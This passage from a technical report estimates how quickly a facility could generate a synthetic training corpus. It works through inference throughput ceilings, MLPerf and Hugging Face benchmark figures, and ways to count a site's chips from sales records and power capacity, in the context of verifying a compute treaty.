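where p is the number of bytes per weight. On an H100, b* is about 295. For a mixture-of-experts model, one multiplies this by the ratio of total to active parameters. Solmaz gives about 2,400 for DeepSeek by using a ratio of 8, but the parameter counts in the same write-up imply a ratio of about 19, and hence a batch of about 5,600.

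At 8-bit precision, DeepSeek-V3 does not fit in the 640 GB of one eight-chip server, but two servers can hold it with 580 GB left for caches. Its cache is small, which Erdil puts at about 60 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision, so it would take about 30 at 8-bit. With 2,000 tokens of context per sequence, 9,700 sequences would fit, and the memory ceiling would be about 25,300 tokens per second per chip.

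That is slightly lower than the arithmetic ceiling calculated without attention, but here attention is too large to ignore. DeepSeek-V3 keeps its cache small by storing keys and values in compressed form, which requires more arithmetic at each step. The attention formula for 61 layers and 128 heads, with the compressed size of 512 in place of the head size, gives 32 billion FLOP per token at this context length, compared with 74 billion for the weights. Including attention lowers the arithmetic ceiling to about 18,700, which makes arithmetic the binding limit. Erdil likewise finds that models with this kind of attention tend to reach the arithmetic limit before the bandwidth limit in long contexts.

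So on the same chip and job, a model with ten times as many parameters has about twice the ceiling. An estimate that scaled r by total model size would be off by a factor of about 20.

### The same model on a current rack

A GB300 rack has about 20 TB of memory and 576 TB/s of bandwidth across its 72 chips. After loading DeepSeek-V3's weights, it has room for the caches of about 320,000 sequences with 2,000 tokens of context each. At that batch size, memory bandwidth would allow about 129,000 tokens per second per chip, but 8-bit arithmetic limits each chip to 47,200, which is 2.5 times the H100's limit. The arithmetic ceiling for the whole rack is 3.4 million tokens per second.

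NVIDIA advertises a 50-fold increase in "AI factory output" for the GB300 over the H100 generation, but that figure is the product of a tenfold gain in speed for each user and a fivefold gain in tokens per megawatt. Speed for each user is irrelevant to an estimate of bulk output, and the fivefold gain is per unit of power, not per chip.

Solmaz's write-up contains a much lower figure for a rack, 128,000 tokens per second. This is a batch of about 2,000 sequences multiplied by 64 steps per second, the rate at which a Rubin chip can read its entire memory. For 2,000 sequences to fill the rack's memory, each would need about 10 GB of cache, which for DeepSeek-V3 means over 300,000 tokens of context. The figure is plausible for conversations of that length but far too low for rewriting web pages.

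The same method gives each chip in a Vera Rubin rack an arithmetic ceiling of about 165,000 tokens per second, nearly nine times the H100's. But by the 16-bit measure in MIRI's draft, a Rubin chip would count as only about four H100-equivalents.

### Prompts also take chip time

Before a model can generate text, the chips must process the prompt and fill the KV cache, a phase called prefill. The token-by-token generation that follows is called decode. In prefill, the chips can process all the prompt's tokens together, so they read the weights once for hundreds or thousands of tokens, and arithmetic almost always limits the speed. Each prompt token takes about as much arithmetic as an output token.

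Processing prompts lowers r, because r counts only output tokens. The rewriting job has 1.5 prompt tokens for each output token. For Llama 3 70B, that adds 210 billion FLOP to the 145 billion needed to write each output token, which lowers the arithmetic ceiling from 13,600 to about 5,600 tokens per second. Arithmetic now limits the job as a whole, even though reading memory limited the writing phase.

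| Model and hardware | Arithmetic ceiling, writing only | Memory ceiling, writing only | Overall ceiling with prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 8 H100s | 13,600 | 9,100 | 5,600 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 16 H100s | 18,700 | 25,300 | 9,100 |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB300 rack | 47,200 | 129,000 | 23,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Vera Rubin rack | 165,000 | 309,000 | 80,600 |

All figures are output tokens per second per chip at 8-bit precision, for prompts of 1,500 tokens and outputs of 1,000. The last column assumes that chips can process some prompts while reading caches for other sequences. If an H100 server had to alternate between the two, Llama 3 70B's ceiling would be about 4,600.

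Many chat services run prefill and decode on separate chips, which keeps one user's long prompt from interrupting another user's reply. This does not give a bulk job more capacity. One H100 generating 9,100 tokens per second would need prefill to process about 13,700 prompt tokens per second, which would occupy nearly all of a second H100. Averaged over both chips, output is again about 4,600 tokens per second per chip. Dividing the output by the number of decode chips alone would overstate r by a factor of two. For bulk generation, the textbook favors interleaving both phases on the same chips and starting a new prompt whenever a place in the batch opens.

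When many prompts begin with the same instructions, the chips can compute that part of the cache once and reuse it, which saves some prefill. A rewriting job saves little this way because each prompt contains a different web page. A job that writes many different texts from one long prompt would save much more.

### Precision, context length and speculative decoding

Storing each number in fewer bits raises the memory ceiling because the chip reads fewer bytes. It also raises the arithmetic ceiling if the chip has faster circuits for lower-precision numbers. At 16 bits, Llama 3 70B's weights would fill 140 GB and each cache would be twice as large, so the memory ceiling on eight H100s would be about 4,000 tokens per second per chip, compared with 9,100 at 8 bits. Using 8 bits more than doubles the ceiling because smaller weights also leave room for more sequences.

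Operators often reduce the precision of the weights alone. That saves memory and bandwidth, but it does not raise the arithmetic ceiling if the chip still does its arithmetic at the old precision. A GB300 chip does 4-bit arithmetic three times as fast as 8-bit. If DeepSeek-V3 used 4-bit arithmetic for its weights and kept 8-bit for attention, the overall ceiling with prompts would rise from 23,000 to about 53,000 tokens per second. This calculation does not show whether the text would still be good enough to train on.

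Context length can matter more than any of these. With an average of 32,768 tokens of context instead of 2,000, only 106 Llama sequences would fit on the H100 server, and the memory ceiling would drop from 9,100 to about 560 tokens per second per chip. On the GB300 rack, DeepSeek-V3's ceiling for writing would fall by a smaller factor, from 47,200 to about 7,900. A figure for short rewrites is therefore of little use for estimating how fast a corpus of long reasoning could be generated, even with the same generator on the same chips.

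In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass. The rule for accepting or rejecting these predictions leaves the large model's output probabilities unchanged. Each user gets text faster because reading the weights and caches once can yield several tokens. In Erdil's model, speculative decoding doubles the speed per request for Llama 3.1 405B at a similar cost per token.

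Speculative decoding does much less for a corpus job, because checking guesses that turn out wrong wastes arithmetic. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model drafts two tokens at a time for Llama 3 70B, and the large model accepts each with 80 percent probability. By Erdil's formula, each check yields 1.8 tokens on average. For writing alone, the memory ceiling rises well above 9,100 tokens per second, but the extra work lowers the arithmetic ceiling to about 11,000, so the gain is at most about a fifth. With prompts included, arithmetic is already the limit, so speculative decoding would reduce total output.

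### Why the result is an upper bound

Chips do not consistently run at their datasheet speeds. Erdil assumes that an H100 can sustain at most 70 percent of its peak arithmetic rate, partly because it slows down when hot, and 75 percent of its peak bandwidth. With the 70 percent limit, the overall ceilings on the H100 fall from 5,600 to about 3,900 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B and from 9,100 to about 6,400 for DeepSeek-V3.

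The chips in a group must also exchange results several times in every layer. The fixed delays in these exchanges total about 4 milliseconds per step for Llama 3 70B, based on Erdil's figures for an eight-chip H100 server. They would more than double the step time at a batch of 16, but add only about a sixth at the largest batch in the table. Sending the data takes additional time, which grows with the batch. In a mixture-of-experts model, some experts also receive more tokens than others, which leaves some chips waiting.

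The calculation also assumes that weights and caches fill all of the memory, although the software needs working space. How To Scale Your Model, which makes similar estimates for Google's chips, suggests that real throughput is perhaps half the theoretical value.

All of these omissions make the ceiling too high, so it can still be used to check reported speeds. If someone reports 20,000 output tokens per second per H100 for a dense 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, the figure must be wrong or must count something else, such as prompt tokens or the output of a whole server. The ceiling also shows which specification matters when comparing chips. Extra bandwidth would do little for DeepSeek-V3 on the rewriting job, but a great deal for Llama 3 70B with long contexts. Only a measurement can show how close a particular combination of chip, model and software comes to the ceiling.

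## Choosing a measured figure for tokens per second

Three organizations publish throughput measurements that could supply r. MLCommons, a consortium of companies, laboratories and universities, runs MLPerf, a set of fixed tests for which chip makers and cloud providers submit results. SemiAnalysis runs its own benchmark, InferenceX. Hugging Face timed 18 models while they rewrote web pages as training text. Hugging Face's runs are the closest to generating a pretraining corpus, but all used H100s. For newer chips, the best substitute is MLPerf's offline test, which, like corpus generation, sets no limit on response time.

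### MLPerf's offline, server and interactive scenarios

An MLPerf Inference test fixes the model, the prompts and a minimum accuracy. Most of the language-model tests come in two or three scenarios. In the offline scenario, the system has all the prompts from the start, and the score is how many tokens it produces per second. In the server scenario, requests arrive over time, as they would from users, and the system has to meet limits on how long a user waits for the first token and how long each later token takes. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, these limits are 2 seconds and 80 milliseconds, so each user gets at least 12.5 tokens per second. The interactive scenario tightens the limits to 1.5 seconds and 15 milliseconds, which raises the minimum to about 67 tokens per second.

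The DeepSeek-R1 test is the most useful of these for a large generator. The model has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, so the ceilings calculated for V3 also apply to it. The prompts are problems in mathematics, science and programming, and the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. An entrant may use lower-precision numbers to gain speed, but the model must keep at least 99 percent of the accuracy it has at 16 bits.

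MLCommons (2026) released version 6.0 of the results on April 1. In the largest entry, NVIDIA linked four GB300 racks, and their 288 chips produced 2,494,310 tokens per second on DeepSeek-R1 offline, or about 8,660 each. NVIDIA also lists 9,821 per chip for the GB300 rack, compared with 5,842 in version 5.1 six months earlier. The chips were the same, so the 68 percent gain came from software. NVIDIA's engineers wrote faster routines for the basic calculations and spread requests more evenly across the chips. Server throughput rose even more, from 2,907 to 8,064 per chip. A measured r therefore needs a date as well as a chip and a model.

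Version 6.1 followed in September 2026 and included the first results for Vera Rubin. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists totals for whole systems. Dividing them by the number of chips gives these figures for DeepSeek-R1:

| System | Chips | Offline, per chip | Server, per chip | Interactive, per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin rack (preview entry) | 72 | 16,435 | 16,332 | 9,066 |
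| GB300 racks | 288 (72 for interactive) | 9,393 | 7,042 | 3,612 |
| GB200 racks | 288 (72 for interactive) | 7,261 | 5,550 | 3,337 |
| B300 servers | 16 | 8,567 | 5,557 | none listed |
| B200 server | 8 | 7,364 | 7,015 | none listed |

On the offline test, a Vera Rubin chip is about 1.75 times as fast as a GB300 chip. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* advertises "up to 3.7x", which matches the interactive test of a different model, Qwen3-VL, that reads product images as well as text. That advantage in response speed doesn't help when generating a corpus. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* reports that the Vera Rubin chip draws 2,300 watts and the GB300 draws 1,400. The offline gain per watt of chip power is therefore only about 7 percent, which matters to a facility whose power supply limits how many chips it can run.

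NVIDIA's tables do not specify whether "tokens per second" counts only output, but this probably makes little difference for DeepSeek-R1. The prompts are short compared with the chains of reasoning the model generates. CoreWeave, a cloud company, also reported 441,740 *output* tokens per second for the same model on 68 GB200 chips in MLPerf Endpoints, a newer MLCommons benchmark. That is 6,496 per chip, only about a tenth below the GB200's offline figure, although the system was handling 16,384 requests at once.

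The scores depend on how well an entrant tuned its software as well as on the hardware. A system should be at least as fast offline, where it has no time limits, as in the server scenario, where it does, because it could always work the same way. Yet in version 6.0 the best GB300 results for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b were 1,096,770 tokens per second in the server scenario and 1,046,150 offline. Nebius' *MLPerf® Inference v6.0* lists both as the company's own results, so one company submitted both. The offline entry was evidently slower than the hardware allowed. An operator with less skilled engineers would fall further below what the hardware can do.

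The choice of model and prompt affects speed far more than tuning does. In version 6.0, a GB300 chip reached 271 tokens per second offline on Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model tested on prompts from collections of long documents. In version 6.1, the same type of chip reached 16,635 offline on gpt-oss-120b, about 61 times as many. That model is also large and well known, but it has only about 5 billion active parameters and was tested on short problems.

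### InferenceX and the cost of a fast reply

SemiAnalysis reruns InferenceX as models and software change. It plots a curve for each system instead of giving a single score. The curve shows throughput per chip against interactivity, the tokens per second that one user receives. An operator moves along the curve by changing the batch size.

In one configuration that SemiAnalysis describes, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cuts throughput per chip from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. The slower setting suits a corpus job because each chip generates about 30 times as many tokens, though a page of 1,000 tokens takes about 40 seconds.

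InferenceX figures often need converting before they can be used as r, because some include prompt tokens. SemiAnalysis' results for TileRT, software that serves one request at a time as fast as possible, show this most clearly. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, TileRT delivered 340 tokens per second to its single user from a server of eight B200s. That is at most 42.5 output tokens per second per chip, but SemiAnalysis reports 160.4 "total tokens" per second per chip, so the total must include prompt tokens. When prompts are eight times as long as answers, the total is nine times the output. If the 5,900 above were a total for prompts and answers of those lengths, r would be only about 660.

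Current figures for the largest open models are harder to use. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that Vera Rubin delivers as much as 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in results that SemiAnalysis had yet to review. Without a baseline, this ratio gives no value for r. The test, AgentX, also replays recorded sessions of coding agents, with a median input of 140,000 tokens, most of which the system can reuse from earlier steps. According to Hardwareluxx, an NVIDIA executive has claimed a 67-fold gain for agent workloads. Neither number contradicts the 1.75 in the MLPerf table, because an "up to" figure is taken where the two systems' performance curves are furthest apart, and the new rack's advantage is largest when long contexts must be served quickly.

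Scaling from DeepSeek-R1 instead gives a rough value for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. R1 has about 37 billion active parameters and V4-Pro has 49 billion. If speed is inversely proportional to active parameters, V4-Pro would generate about 7,100 tokens per second per GB300 chip and 12,400 per Vera Rubin chip, with short prompts and no time limits. This estimate ignores differences in the models' attention and any difference in tuning, so it could easily be wrong by half.

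Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 has a trillion parameters but only 32 billion active ones, so the same scaling would make it slightly faster than R1. At R1's offline speed, one GB300 rack generates about 2.4 billion tokens an hour. Hugging Face says readers won't generate billions of tokens per hour with a trillion-parameter model, which fits its example, where 16 chips work on at most 16 problems at once.

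### Hugging Face's rephrasing runs on H100s

Hugging Face ran its benchmark to prepare for FinePhrase, a synthetic dataset of 486 billion tokens. Every model rewrote educational web pages as step-by-step tutorials of up to 4,096 tokens. Each run processed up to 10,000 pages on H100s with vLLM, the serving program DatologyAI also used for Trinity's data. The benchmark measured output tokens per second per chip.

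The team defined 801 configurations for the 18 models. It first varied how many chips shared one copy of a model, how many sequences they could work on at once, and how many tokens they could process in one pass. Starting from the best of those settings, it then varied how much memory the software could use and tried several kinds of speculative decoding. It cut off any run that took longer than about two hours, since such a configuration could not compete anyway. The best results for six of the models were:

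| Generator | Output tokens per second per H100 |
|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 45,540 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 9,200 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8,086 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6,443 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6,117 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1,724 |

The number in each model's name is its total parameter count, in millions or billions. The largest model in the table, gpt-oss-120b, is more than three times as fast as Gemma-3-27B, because Gemma is dense and gpt-oss-120b has only about 5 billion active parameters. Hugging Face therefore calls large mixture-of-experts models the best compromise between quality and speed.

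Tuning nearly doubled the gpt-oss figure, from 3,138 to 6,117. With 4-bit weights, the whole model just fits on one H100, and by default each chip ran its own copy. That left room for a KV cache of only about 45,500 tokens, enough for five maximum-length sequences, so the chip was reading a large set of weights for very few pages at a time. When two chips shared one copy, each held half the weights, and the pair had room for about 810,000 tokens of cache, enough for 99 maximum-length sequences. The chips then had to exchange results, but this slowed them little because the model has so few active parameters.

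With the default settings, an operator would have needed twice as many chips, or twice as long, to generate the same corpus. This gain was unusual, but tuning improved Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B by at most 2 percent, because the default settings already made full use of the available memory.

Speculative decoding sped up the small SmolLM2 models and slowed down many others. Hugging Face used versions that need no second model and instead guess the next tokens from repeated phrases in the prompt or earlier output, which can work well when a model is rewriting a page. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the best method raised throughput by 75 percent over the default. Without it, this model would have been slower than gpt-oss-120b, despite having a third of the active parameters. For gpt-oss-120b, one method had only 20 to 31 percent of its guesses accepted and cut throughput by 16 percent. Larger models probably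 reuse less of the source's wording, which makes their next tokens harder to guess this way.

Real corpora can be much slower to write than this benchmark suggests. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi et al., 2026), the FinePhrase paper, compiles the compute used to generate three earlier datasets. For one of them, REWIRE, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 400 billion tokens in about 352,000 H100-hours, or about 316 tokens per second per chip. The prompt asked the model to reason and plan before rewriting each page. If REWIRE's makers discarded the planning text, generating it took chip time without adding to the token count. The hours may also include time when the chips were idle or the software had failed, which benchmarks leave out.

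### Measured speeds against the ceilings

The table below compares six measurements with the arithmetic ceiling for the same model and chip. The ceilings are 8-bit for the MLPerf rows. They are 16-bit for the Hugging Face rows, assuming those models did their arithmetic at 16 bits. The Llama 2 figure comes from Wccftech's *MLPerf v5.1 AI Inference Benchmark Showdown*, which gives 31,383 tokens per second for eight H200s. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory and the same arithmetic rate.

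| Model and chip | Ceiling, writing only | Measured | Measured as share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, H200 | 14,100 | 3,923 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GB300 | 47,200 | 9,393 | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Vera Rubin | 165,000 | 16,435 | 10% |
| Gemma-3-27B, H100 | 18,300 | 1,724 | 9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, H100 | 98,900 | 6,117 | 6% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, H100 | 291,000 | 9,200 | 3% |

All the measurements are well below the rule of thumb in How To Scale Your Model, which is half the ceiling, and their shares of the ceiling differ by a factor of nine. Multiplying a ceiling by a standard fraction is therefore not a safe way to get r.

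Part of the gap between the measured speeds and the ceilings arises because the ceilings count only the work of writing, while Hugging Face's models also had to read a web page for every tutorial. If each output token came with 1.5 prompt tokens, Gemma's ceiling would be about 7,300, and the measured speed would be 24 percent of it. Longer context would also lower DeepSeek-R1's ceiling. The figure of 47,200 assumes an average of 2,000 tokens of context, but a long chain of reasoning needs more. At 4,000 tokens, the ceiling would be about 36,000, and the GB300's share of it would rise to 26 percent.

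Memory accounts for more of the gap, because in Hugging Face's runs an H100 often could not hold enough sequences to keep its arithmetic units busy. Gemma-3-27B used 97 to 98 percent of its cache space at the default settings, which left no room for a larger batch.

Fixed delays also slow generation. Conventional software runs a model as thousands of small programs, called kernels, one after another, and starting and stopping each one takes time. This can waste a lot of time when there is a single user, as SemiAnalysis' tests of GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, show. At 8-bit precision, the bandwidth of eight B200s would allow about 1,500 tokens per second, but the best result with conventional software was 136. TileRT, which compiles the whole model into one continuously running program, reached 494. Large batches spread the delays over many more tokens, but in a small model each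 step is so short that the delays still take up much of the time. This helps explain why SmolLM2-1.7B has the lowest share in the table, and why it is only 43 percent faster than Qwen3-8B with a fifth of the parameters.

New hardware also starts out far below its limit because engineers haven't yet learned to use it. Vera Rubin's 8-bit arithmetic is 3.5 times as fast as the GB300's, but its first DeepSeek-R1 result was only 1.75 times as high. The GB300 started similarly and then gained 68 percent in six months. Its gains have since slowed, at least on this test, with the offline result for 288 GB300s rising 8 percent between versions 6.0 and 6.1. An estimate for the next few years should allow for Vera Rubin to improve by more than 8 percent, but not assume that it will close the gap between 1.75 and 3.5.

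### Common misreadings and how to spot them

Counting prompt tokens as output makes r too high, sometimes by several times. The check applied to TileRT works on any report that gives the number of simultaneous requests, which is multiplied by the speed each user gets and divided by the number of chips. A published throughput well above the result must include input. The error is largest when the model condenses its source. Hugging Face found that its prompt for turning pages into tables produced a quarter as many tokens as the page contained, so a count of all tokens would be five times the output.

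A figure from a fast-reply test understates a facility's speed. On the GB300, DeepSeek-R1's interactive result is 38 percent of its offline result. Readers can recognize such a figure by an attached time limit or a speed per user of 100 tokens per second or more.

Benchmark tables usually give totals for whole systems, and the systems differ in size. In the version 6.1 table, 288 GB300s score 2,705,130 and 72 Vera Rubin chips score 1,183,327, so the older chip has the higher total even though it is slower per chip. Mistaking a system's total for a single chip's speed multiplies r by eight for an eight-chip server and by 72 for a 72-chip rack. Comparing the figure with the ceiling usually reveals the mistake. For example, the eight-chip B200 server's 58,913 tokens per second on DeepSeek-R1 would be impossible for one chip of that generation, whose limit is about 47,000.

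A small model's speed can't be assumed for text that requires a large model's quality. An estimate that a hundred thousand H100s could each write 9,200 tokens per second is fair for SmolLM2-1.7B, but it doesn't apply to the kind of original reasoning that only a much larger model can write. If a report gives a speed without naming the generator, dividing the chip's peak arithmetic rate by twice the speed gives the largest possible number of active parameters. For an H100 at 8 bits and 9,200 tokens per second, that is about 108 billion. Real systems reach a few percent to a quarter of the peak rate, so the true number is more likely below 30 billion.

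Finally, a figure such as REWIRE's, which divides finished tokens by chip-hours, may already include idle time, in which case multiplying it by u would count that time twice. The hours in the FinePhrase paper's row of that comparison match the benchmark speed exactly, so the 30-fold advantage that Niklaus and colleagues report over REWIRE may partly come from comparing a test with a production run.

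### Low, middle and high values

The estimates below use the H100 for old hardware and the GB300 for new. All values are output tokens per second per chip.

| Hardware | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 500 | 2,000 | 9,000 |
| GB300 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 20,000 |

The low value for the H100, 500 tokens per second, is for a large dense model rewriting pages. It lies between the 316 that REWIRE achieved, possibly with idle time included, and the roughly 660 that a 70-billion-parameter model would manage if speed fell from Gemma-3-27B's in proportion to size. The low value for the GB300, 3,000, is for a generator the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro doing the same job. The estimate of 7,100 for that model assumed short prompts, and the ceilings suggest that reading a web page for each output would roughly halve it, to about 3,500. Rounding down to 3,000 allows for tuning that is less expert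 than in an MLPerf entry.

The middle values assume a generator with tens of billions of active parameters. For the GB300, the middle value is DeepSeek-R1's offline result of 9,393 tokens per second, rounded down. It suits a corpus of worked problems or other text written from short prompts, and rewriting long pages would be slower. For the H100, the middle value is based on Gemma-3-27B's measured 1,724 tokens per second. If H100s running DeepSeek-R1 reached 20 percent of their ceiling, as GB300s do, they would produce about 1,800 tokens per second when rewriting pages, which is close to the Gemma figure, and 3,700 from short prompts.

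The high values are for small generators. The high value for the H100 comes from SmolLM2-1.7B. For new hardware, the nearest measurement is of Llama 3.1 8B, which produced 171,114 tokens per second on eight B300s in MLPerf 6.1 while summarizing news articles. That is 21,389 tokens per second per chip, and the B300 is nearly the same chip as the GB300.

The middle values assume a larger generator than gpt-oss-120b because its text would save a group more time in a breakout. But gpt-oss-120b is also a capable model, and it ran at 6,117 tokens per second on the H100 and 16,635 on the GB300. For someone satisfied with its writing, those are the right figures, and the corpus would take a third to a half as long as the middle values imply.

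For a facility with Vera Rubin chips, 16,000 tokens per second is a reasonable middle value for now. It rests on a single preview entry by the chip's manufacturer, and better software will probably raise it.

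## Counting the accelerators and the time they have available

Besides throughput, a facility's output depends on its number of chips (N), their utilization (u) and the share of capacity used for the corpus (s). Outside analysts can often estimate N to within a factor of about 1.5, but they have much less evidence about u and s.

### Inventories and sales records

Under MIRI's draft, an analyst would start from each state's register of chips, though owners may leave some out. According to the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which presents a similar treaty, a site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would likely be hard to hide because of its size and power use, and intelligence services could probably locate one with about 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find a site with 1,000 chips, and the search would likely become quite difficult below 100.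 To find smaller sites, authorities would need sales records, mandatory reporting and interviews with people who build data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts (MW), or roughly 10,000 H100s.

Undeclared chips make N too low, so the estimated time is too long. Registered chips that are broken or switched off have the opposite effect.

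Chips can also be counted from sales. The database *AI Chip Sales*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how many chips the major designers have sold, mainly from financial reports, company statements and analysts' figures. It converts the chips to H100-equivalents using dense 8-bit arithmetic rates, whereas MIRI's draft uses 16-bit rates. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch puts total sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 12 to 16 million of these were operating by then, assuming that chips go into service one or two quarters after sale.

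Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the chip total at the end of 2025. OpenAI rents nearly all of its hardware. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents that December, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

Companies spread their chips over many buildings, so these totals give only an upper limit for any one site. They are more useful for checking a state's register of chips. If the state declares far fewer chips than its companies bought, some are missing from the register. The check would be coarse, since most of Epoch's sales estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The ownership data is also incomplete. In the Epoch data that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents had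 a known owner. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Those 3.4 million could fill more than 30 sites of 100,000 H100s.

Sales records tend to overstate the number of working chips, because some sold chips are not yet installed and Epoch AI does not subtract retired ones. But a total from a year ago would be far too low, because the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

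### Estimating the chips from a site's power

For a single site, the best outside evidence is usually its electricity supply. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses this formula:

chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and lighting. Chip power is the maximum sustained draw listed on the chip's datasheet, which is 1,400 watts for a GB300. For recent NVIDIA racks, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.53 to cover the rest of the server, such as ordinary processors and network links, and by 1.14 to cover equipment outside the servers, such as switches. One GB300 therefore needs about 2,440 watts of IT power. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses a multiplier of 1.82 for H100 systems, so each H100 needs about 1,270 watts.

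If the owner has not disclosed a site's power, Epoch estimates it from permits or from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. It multiplies the number of cooling units by a typical capacity for their type and size, then adjusts for heat from other equipment. Where another estimate was available, the cooling model's result was between 77 and 118 percent of it. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

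The method also works only for sites that someone has found. Epoch estimates that its directory covers about 45 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent.

The largest site in the directory is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX. Epoch AI puts its IT power at 1,246 MW. Dividing by 2,440 watts per chip gives about 510,000 chips.

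SpaceX has disclosed enough to check this result. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* cites the company's S-1, the document filed before selling shares to the public. The filing lists 110,000 GB200 processors with about 210 MW, 110,000 GB300s with 220 MW, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s with over 400 MW. Epoch interprets the megawatt figures as server power. The totals are 440,000 chips and 830 MW, or about 1,890 watts per chip. Including equipment outside the servers raises this to 2,150 watts per chip, at which 1,246 MW would support about 580,000 chips. Epoch's figure for the site's computing capacity, 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, implies nearly the same number if each chip counts as about 2.5 H100s.

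The first calculation gave 12 percent fewer chips, partly because its multiplier of 1.53 comes from GB200 servers. A GB300 chip draws more power than a GB200 chip, but the rest of the server may not draw more.

Epoch finds that about 80 percent of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 580,000 chips, that means a range of roughly 410,000 to 810,000. The low end is unlikely, because the clusters in the S-1 alone contain 440,000 chips. For a site whose owner discloses nothing, an analyst should use the full range, or a wider one if the chip type is also uncertain.

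An estimate like this also needs a date. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on November 6, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, the figure for June. The 300 MW difference is enough to power about 140,000 chips.

The table below shows what several common mistakes would do to the estimate of 580,000 chips.

| Mistake | Chips at Colossus 2 | Effect on the estimated time |
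|---|---|---|
| Dividing IT power by the chip's 1,400 watts alone | 890,000 | 35% too short |
| Using the power of the whole facility, about 1.4 times IT power | 810,000 | 29% too short |
| Using average power draw, typically 60–80% of capacity | 350,000–460,000 | 25–67% too long |
| Entering H100-equivalents as if they were GB300s | 1,475,000 | 61% too short |
| Assuming that the chips are H100s | 980,000 | 2.7 times too long |

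The last mistake raises N but still makes the time too long, because the middle value of r is 2,000 tokens per second for an H100 and 9,000 for a GB300.

Strictly, GB200 refers to a module with two chips, but Epoch notes that people who write about "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 single chips. SpaceX's numbers fit that reading, since 1,900 watts is enough for one chip and its share of a server but too little for two.

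### Four standard fleets

The time estimates use four fleet sizes. The smallest is 16 H100s, the most that an owner could keep outside a declared facility under MIRI's draft. The others are 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 accelerators, either H100s or GB300s. The table uses 2,280 watts per GB300, based on SpaceX's figure for its first GB300 cluster.

| Fleet | IT power with H100s | IT power with GB300s | Could outsiders find it? |
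|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 20 kilowatts | not applicable | Very difficult |
| 1,000 accelerators | 1.3 MW | 2.3 MW | Unclear |
| 10,000 accelerators | 13 MW | 23 MW | Probably |
| 100,000 accelerators | 127 MW | 228 MW | Almost certainly |

The 16 H100s fit in two standard servers. The draft sets its limit in H100-equivalents, so an owner using newer GB300s could keep only about six.

Even the largest fleet is modest by current standards, since Colossus 2 has nearly six times as many chips. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is closer to that fleet in size. Epoch estimates that it has 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, which is about 80,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, depending on which of Epoch's figures for Colossus 2 one uses.

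Doubling N halves the time, so results for these fleets are easy to scale to other sites. At the smallest sizes, though, the generator has to fit in memory. DeepSeek-V3 needs both servers in the 16-chip fleet, so if either one fails, generation stops.

### Failures, restarts and scheduling

Utilization covers the output a fleet loses when hardware breaks, software crashes or chips wait for work.

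Hardware failures matter less when generating a corpus than in a large training run. In training, thousands of chips update the same weights together, so one failure can stop them all. A generating fleet runs many separate copies of a model, and a failed server stops only the copy that uses it. If every pair of servers running a copy of DeepSeek-V3 broke down once a month and took a full day to repair, the fleet would lose about 3 percent of its output.

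Restarts also take little time. The servers have to reload about 700 GB of weights and rewrite the pages that were in progress when they failed. With 9,700 pages of 1,000 tokens, half finished on average, a failure would lose about 5 million tokens. At 2,000 tokens per second each, the 16 chips could regenerate them in under three minutes. A failure loses much more time only if nobody notices for hours that a server has stopped.

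Scheduling can reduce the available time much more. Hugging Face generated text for its experiments by splitting the work into 100 parallel tasks on a cluster that runs SLURM, a program that assigns jobs to machines. On such a cluster, a task may have to wait while others use the chips. Some tasks also take longer than the rest, so chips that finish early may sit idle toward the end of a job.

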